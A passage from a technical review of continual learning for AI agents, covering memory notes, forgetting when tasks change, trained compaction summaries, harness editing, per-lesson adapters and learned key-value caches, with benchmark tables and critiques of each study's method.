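| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

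Keeping the full conversation worked better than the notepad and the ACE playbook, but Mem0 matched it and Claude Code came close, so the paper's conclusion that it works better than dedicated memory systems holds for only some of them. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which has slightly different figures, Claude Code and Sonnet with the full conversation tie at 24.1%. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each agent without memory only once per task and did not account for random variation in that run.

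The averages hide large differences between tasks. With its notepad, Sonnet made the best sales forecasts of any system, scoring 10.1 out of 12, compared with 4.3 without memory. In poker, the notepad reduced its winnings from 317 big blinds (the standard bet) to 115. The opponents changed several times during the game, so Sonnet may have kept using notes about an earlier opponent.

In some cases, agents paid too much attention to the latest result. After one sales forecast, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it predicted almost no growth. Its score fell slightly, and the next year it predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product. In the disease studies, another agent gave 28 of 36 patient groups the same estimate because the current study lacked the measurements that defined them. It had seen those measurements in earlier studies but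 didn't use them.

CL-Bench has no final test on unseen tasks. A new question about the same database is harder to answer from memory than a repeated question, but it resembles the earlier questions much more than one about another company's database would. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent gets better at working with databases in general.

### What agents forget as their tasks change

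An agent that moves to a different kind of task may damage what it learned on the previous one. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agent got 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, and so on, without being told when the kind changed. After each block of 50, the researchers tested it on every kind of task in the series.

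The study compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank writes lessons after each task and later retrieves only the most similar one. GEPA rewrites a section of the system prompt that applies to every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the stored files and the harness's code. The table shows the averages over four series, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain just after practising a task | Loss while practising other tasks | Gain at the end |
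|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The second column adds two kinds of loss. An agent can do worse on a task it has not yet practised, because of rules meant for other tasks. For example, practising science experiments with GEPA lowered Gemini's score on a set of software-tool tasks by 5.5 points before it had tried any of them. An agent can also forget a task after practising it.

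Chen and colleagues conclude that methods that learn more also forget more. GEPA fits this pattern, but Meta-Harness learned less than ReasoningBank on average and still forgot slightly more. The measure of forgetting also overstates it, because it counts every fall in a score and ignores every rise, so random variation will always look like some forgetting. With GEPA, for example, Gemini's gain on the science experiments grew from 4.7 to 7.5 points while it practised other tasks, and the measure records this improvement as zero.

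The clearest case of real forgetting came from two kinds of request that look almost the same. In the first block, users left out necessary information, and the agent had to ask for it. In the second, users supplied everything, and asking unnecessary questions counted against the agent. With GEPA, Gemini learned to ask in the first block and mostly stopped in the second:

| | Asked for the missing information | Gain in accuracy on those requests |
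|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 29.8% | 15.5 points |
| After the second block | 11.2% | 2.5 points |

ReasoningBank kept the old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the second block for 52% of requests with missing information, and its gain on those requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5. A better similarity threshold would not have helped, since requests of different kinds were as similar to each other as requests of the same kind.

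The two lessons are compatible. "Ask the user only if something is missing" would have worked in both blocks, just as "larger first only if descending" fixed the sorting note in the ReHarness example. This kind of forgetting happens when rules leave out their conditions, so a model could avoid some of it by including them.

Lessons can also disappear when a model shortens its notes. When one series moved from databases to software tools, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one section less than a third as long, and a four-point gain on one database disappeared. In another series, GEPA left the old sections unchanged and added new ones, and the agent showed no forgetting. Mixing the tasks together instead of presenting them in blocks didn't solve the problem, and in the longest series it cut GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9.

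*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports more severe forgetting in programming. Agents first adapted their harness to SWE-Bench, where the task is to fix bugs, and then to SWT-Bench, where the task is to write tests that reproduce bugs. Afterwards, they could solve almost none of the SWE-Bench tasks.

By contrast, Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting in Continual-ARC, even on tasks the agent had last seen long before the final test. The cache and the program library store each task's material separately, so a new task can't overwrite an old one. Each update to the trained model included practice on all its earlier games.

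### Where stronger models change the results

Memory helped more in *SCLATE* (2026), which compares ten combinations of harness and memory using ten models over 346 rounds of tasks. Every memory set-up beat the same harness without one, but adding a specialised memory system did not reliably improve on the memory already built into the harness. Agents without a memory system could still search the records of earlier sessions, so the baseline was not a complete reset. Gemini 3.7 Flash searched these records far more than the other models did, and it had the highest score without a memory system.

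Memory can also do harm when the tasks were not designed to build on each other. *No Reset* (2026), from researchers at Meta, adapts existing tests of office and programming agents so that the agent keeps its state from one task to the next. Some models became less accurate. They saved effort by reusing scripts and earlier findings, but they also carried over assumptions without checking them. Training the models in such sessions reduced the problem.

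Stronger models have less to gain from memory on tasks they can already do. As GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort in Continual-ARC rose from low to high, the maximum possible saving from perfect memory fell from 51% to 27% of the budget. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of the benchmark's easiest kind of puzzle on its first attempt after seeing three demonstrations, so those puzzles now reveal little about how well such a model learns.

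Stronger models, however, are better at using what they store. The instructions to save programs didn't help Qwen but worked well for GLM and GPT-6 Luna. They also worked for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where it saved 0.66 on familiar tasks with the instructions and nothing measurable without them. Even with the instructions, it saved nothing measurable on unseen tasks.

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the Prime Agent harness helped Kimi play each level better, but the notes Kimi kept between levels added nothing. Kimi solved 25.8% of the levels on its own and 65.8% in Prime Agent. It still solved 65.8% in Prime Agent when the researchers wiped its memory before every level.

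Kimi effectively ran at its lowest reasoning effort, so even these results don't show what the best models can do. In Anthropic's experiments, the newest Claude models tested their guesses and turned them into rules without being told to, which the agents in Continual-ARC rarely did. Lenton and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to write a private set of puzzles and check their difficulty, but have not yet tested whether it learns from its own notes.

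## Training as a complement or alternative to notes

In Continual-ARC, a small model got clearly better at unseen puzzles only after researchers trained its weights. Training can do three different things: teach a model to write and use notes well, move the notes' contents into the weights, or store experience as numbers that the model reads in place of text. The puzzle result is therefore not necessarily a reason to replace notes with training.

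### Learning to use a fixed set of notes

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes an experiment in which the notes stayed the same throughout training. A separate agent, built on Claude models, wrote the notes about three collections of files: a simulated law firm with about 100 million tokens of documents, the data of a simulated office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal workspace. Engram then trained open models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high rewards. The reward rose with accuracy and fell with the cost of the attempt.

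In Engram's example, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The agent reads in a note that one document replaced another on September 1, then opens the newer document to check the exact commands. Much of the skill is in choosing which note to read and knowing when to go back to the original file.

Training raised accuracy on new questions by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model without training, using the same notes. It cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. The trained model still outperformed the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, so it can't simply have memorised their original contents.

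According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram sells agents for large shared workspaces and trains models on its customers' information. It therefore has an interest in showing that training works. The trained agent never wrote a note. The test questions were new but came from the same workspaces as the training tasks, so some of the gain may come from knowing one company's files better.

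### Learning to write summaries

The best evidence on writing concerns compaction. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of summary writer affects bug fixing. GLM-4.7-Flash tried to fix software bugs, and different models wrote the summaries whenever its context filled up. It fixed 50.5% of the bugs with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B.

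The researchers then trained models both to act and to write summaries. When an attempt succeeded, they rewarded the summaries along with the ordinary actions. The table shows success rates with compaction on during the test.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
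| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, rewarding only actions | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, rewarding actions and summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from practising with summaries, and rewarding the summaries added less than two points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, nearly all the gain came from rewarding the summaries, though 4.5 points on that benchmark is only four tasks.

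The summaries got longer and more detailed when training rewarded them, and shorter when it didn't. So models may write vague summaries partly because nobody has trained them on the consequences. Z.AI also trained its open model GLM-5.2 this way.

Rewarding the final result is a blunt method, because an attempt can include three summaries and hundreds of actions, and a failure doesn't show which of them was bad. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. They compare what the model does after compaction with what it would have done with its earlier context intact. If h is that earlier context and h′ is the shortened one, the distortion is

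D = Σ KL( P(next token | h′) ‖ P(next token | h) )

summed over the tokens the model writes before the next compaction. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Summaries with a low D earn a higher reward. The model also learns to act, with only the summary in view, more as it would have with the earlier context.

Qwen3.5-4B trained this way scored 4.6 points higher on research questions and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than when trained with a reward for success alone. D is a practical test of whether a summary is sufficient, but only for the rest of the same task. If Monday's summary had dropped the compiler requirement, D would have risen only if the requirement affected Monday's remaining work.

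Training a model to write notes for later tasks is harder, because the reward arrives only when a future task needs them. In June 2026, Letta proposed training specialised "memory models" by rewarding them for how well an agent does on later tasks with their notes. Letta concedes that notes by general-purpose models become generic and lossy after repeated revision, and blames training that rewards models only for finishing the current task. Its essay gives no results. Dria's *mem-agent* is a small working example, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to keep memory files in plain text. On Dria's own benchmark, only a model nearly 60 times as large rivalled it.

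### Learning to edit a harness

*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to improve harnesses. The trained model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads a harness's code and a report on its performance, then writes a change. A frozen model solves problems with the changed harness, and its score is the trained model's main reward.

The researchers tested the proposer on 21 kinds of reasoning puzzle that were not used in its training. After one revision by the untrained proposer, harnesses scored an average of 0.32 out of 1, worse than with no revision. The average was 0.62 after one revision by the trained proposer, and 0.56 after one by the larger model that had supplied examples for the first stage of training.

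The skills that transferred may have been fairly simple. The trained proposer usually added a loop that let the solver write and run code, which helps with many kinds of puzzle. It also wrote fewer harnesses that crashed or scored zero.

A second proposer, trained on one set of questions that require several searches, made more varied changes. On MuSiQue, which it had not trained on, about 15% of answers were exact after a single revision and 27% after ten successive revisions. One common edit kept summaries for choosing the next search but gave the original passages to the model call that wrote the answer.

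The skill of revising a harness therefore transferred, although the proposer still needed scored practice questions from each new kind of task.

### Moving lessons into the weights

Distillation can train a model to behave without a piece of text as it already behaves with it. If x is a task and n is a note, training changes the weights from θ to θ′ so that

P(answer | x, θ′) ≈ P(answer | x, n, θ)

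In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. It is then trained on its successful second attempts, with the reflection deleted from the input.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) stores each lesson in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that the harness can attach to the model or remove. When an agent fails a task, it studies its log and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. Training on these examples takes about a minute and a half on one chip and produces an 85-megabyte adapter. If the agent later fails a similar task, the harness can attach that adapter and let it try again.

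On 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 38.8% to 55.8%, about ten points higher than with the reflections in its context. The comparison may favour the adapters somewhat, because they learned from examples written out from each reflection. Extra attempts also explain part of the gain. With up to three attempts and no lessons, the model solved 49.7% of the tasks, and with six it matched the adapters, which needed an average of 2.1 attempts.

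Agents did not retain many of the lessons. They were given three more attempts at each of 185 tasks that agents had failed on three benchmarks. Agents with adapters solved 18.9% of them on all three attempts, compared with 9.7% for agents that simply retried. Some lessons did help with new tasks. Adapters trained on 28 easier GAIA tasks raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without adapters reached 43%.

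Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tried to move a whole harness into the weights of Qwen3.5-9B. They had another model develop a specialised harness for each of three kinds of work. Qwen then worked in a plain harness with only a command line, while GPT-5.6 Sol used the specialised harness as a guide to check each action before it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol either approved the action or made the smallest correction it could. For instance, if Qwen declared a task finished too early, GPT-5.6 Sol could substitute a command that checked the work. The researchers trained Qwen on the corrected logs and then tested it alone.

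| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Plain harness, after training | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model did slightly better without the specialised harnesses than the untrained model did with them, and it read 27% to 87% fewer tokens per task. It did worse in chemistry, where the harness supplied knowledge about reactions and a program for checking molecules. Habits such as reopening a saved file to check it were easier to train.

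The chemistry task also shows that a good teacher isn't enough. Training on 500 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts left Qwen at 12%. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections gave 11% when GPT-5.6 Sol had no guidance from the harness, 15% when it knew the right answers, and 30% when it had the guidance. Training on corrections is closer to an ordinary saxophone lesson than to Patel's version, since the teacher corrects the student's playing as it happens. But like the training in Continual-ARC, it needs a stronger model as the teacher.

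### Training the model and the harness together

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's weights for a while with the current harness, then searches for a harness that suits the new weights, and repeats. On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, this beat training only the weights or changing only the harness by 7.7 to 24.4 points.

The results show when the model limits an agent and when the harness does. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-2B wrote such long answers that 95.8% of them hit the length limit. Harness search alone barely helped, solving 0.4% of the problems, while training alone solved 15.4% and alternating between the two solved 24.8%. On the search questions, the harness controlled which documents the model saw. Harness search raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 26.9% to 60.6%. It matched the best accuracy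 from training with about 6% as many attempts, not counting the work of the model that proposed the harnesses.

The order of training and harness search also mattered. When the researchers did all the training first and then all the harness search, the mathematics score was only 15.6%. They think the model had adapted too closely to a harness that then changed. All these figures are the best test scores each method reached at any point, so every method looks better than it would in practice. The models were also very small.

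*JoMoHa* (2026) also trains the model that writes the harness. In its main comparison, the joint system scored 97.0%, compared with 90.5% when the harness writer stayed frozen, 89.5% when only the task-solving model was trained, and 80.5% when only the harness was improved.

### Memory that people can't read

A summary has to be in words, but a model works with numbers. For each token it reads, each layer computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, and then take in the corresponding values. If q represents what the current token is looking for, and K and V are the stored keys and values, then, leaving out a scaling factor,

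output = softmax(qKᵀ)V

Softmax turns the matches between q and the keys into proportions that add up to 1. The software that runs the model normally keeps K and V in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again.

A learned cache replaces K and V with much shorter lists that produce nearly the same outputs. At 50 times compression, a 50,000-token log would take up the space of 1,000 tokens. Each entry in the cache can combine information from many tokens instead of representing a particular one. Monday's one-line note left out the two failed fixes, but a learned cache of the log might still let the model answer a question about them, although it can lose details too.

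*Cartridges* (2025) introduces a way to train such caches. A model writes questions about one part of a text at a time. Training then adjusts the cache until a model with only the cache answers much as it would with the text in its context. The model's weights stay frozen. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives the usual compression as 10 to 100 times. In the original experiments, caches for different documents also worked when joined together. The caches worked better than adapters trained on the same material, both for questions about the text and for other tasks.

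Training a cache is slow and takes a lot of compute. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, calculate the cache more directly and report up to 50 times compression within seconds, with little loss of quality on some datasets. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the method keeps the keys that matter most to a set of sample queries, then solves for values that reproduce the original outputs. Choosing the sample queries means guessing what the model will need, which is also the basic difficulty with writing notes.

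These results measure how well a model can use a compressed text. *Cartridges* mentions long-term memory for chatbots only as a hope. A cache that lets a model answer questions about last month's work might not help an agent do new work better.

### Forgetting, cost and control

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights take part in many different behaviours. Suppose L_new is the model's error on new examples and L_old its error on old tasks. After a small training step of size η, the old error changes by about

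−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The gradient of an error, ∇L, is the direction in which that error rises fastest. A training step on a new task also lowers the error on old tasks if the gradients for the new and old tasks point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Nothing in the training prevents that rise unless it also includes old tasks.

Developers can mix old tasks into the training, as Lenton and colleagues did, or use separate adapters, which can't overwrite one another. But with separate adapters, the harness has to choose the right one, much as it has to find the right note. Kansal and colleagues found that an agent with the wrong adapter did worse than one without an adapter. Putting all the lessons into one adapter also worked less well than keeping them separate.

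Ye and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they trained one model on all three kinds of work. It scored 47% on spreadsheets, slightly better than the spreadsheet specialist, but only 39.3% on AppWorld, where that task's specialist scored 58.9%. They expect more data and a better mix of it to narrow the gap.

| Method | Forgetting | Cost | Inspection | Rollback | Transfer to the next model |
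|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | A rewrite can delete facts | Cheap to store, but the agent pays to read them each time | Anyone can read them | Restore the old file | The notes carry over |
| Training to use notes | The notes stay outside the weights | At Engram, 5–30% of the cost of building the notes | People can read the notes but not the skill | Restore the old weights | The notes carry over, but the skill needs new training |
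| Lessons in shared weights | New training can damage old skills | Training for each update, then no extra text to read | Only through tests | Restore the old weights and lose every later lesson | Needs new training |
| One adapter per lesson | Lessons can't overwrite one another, but the wrong one may load | About 1.5 minutes of training and 85 MB each for a 27B model | Only through tests | Remove the adapter | Needs new training |
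| Learned cache | Compression can lose details | From seconds to a long training run | Only through tests | Delete the cache | Needs rebuilding from the text |

### Learning in text or in weights

Letta considers the last column the most important, arguing in its essay *Continual Learning in Token Space* that "The weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists." Letta adds that training shared weights on the private experience of millions of users could leak one user's information to another. Separate weights for each user would avoid this, but someone would have to select the data and check the results for every update. Written feedback can also explain what went wrong, while reinforcement learning often provides only a score.

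Letta's one exception is Cursor's code-completion model, which keeps learning from its users but improves for all of them at once instead of adapting to each. In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) also favour learning in text. They call weight updates promising but delicate, because trained weights entangle knowledge with skills.

Parts of this case now look weaker. An 85-megabyte adapter is easy to keep or delete, despite Letta's argument that models are too large to store a copy for every update. A developer who saves the examples used to train an adapter can train another one for the next model, so the lesson need not disappear with the old weights. This isn't an option for someone using a closed model they can't train. Letta, which offers a coding agent built around text memory, expects agents to eventually move some memories into weights to save space in the context window.

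The founders of Engram start with training rather than notes. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes their plan to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, so that the model has the kind of knowledge about a company that an employee gains over several years. The strongest version of this view is that only weights generalise, because notes and harnesses direct a model's existing abilities without adding to them. Kansal and colleagues make this argument about harnesses.

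The Continual-ARC result and the transfer from easier to harder GAIA tasks both fit that view. But frozen models have also improved on new household tasks when given their own past successes as examples, and on new AppWorld tasks when given an ACE playbook. Training doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Qwen gained nothing in chemistry from 500 attempts by a far stronger model. Engram uses both training and notes. It got its gain of 7 to 20 points by training models to read notes, and its work with the legal software company Harvey combines trained weights with notes and document search.
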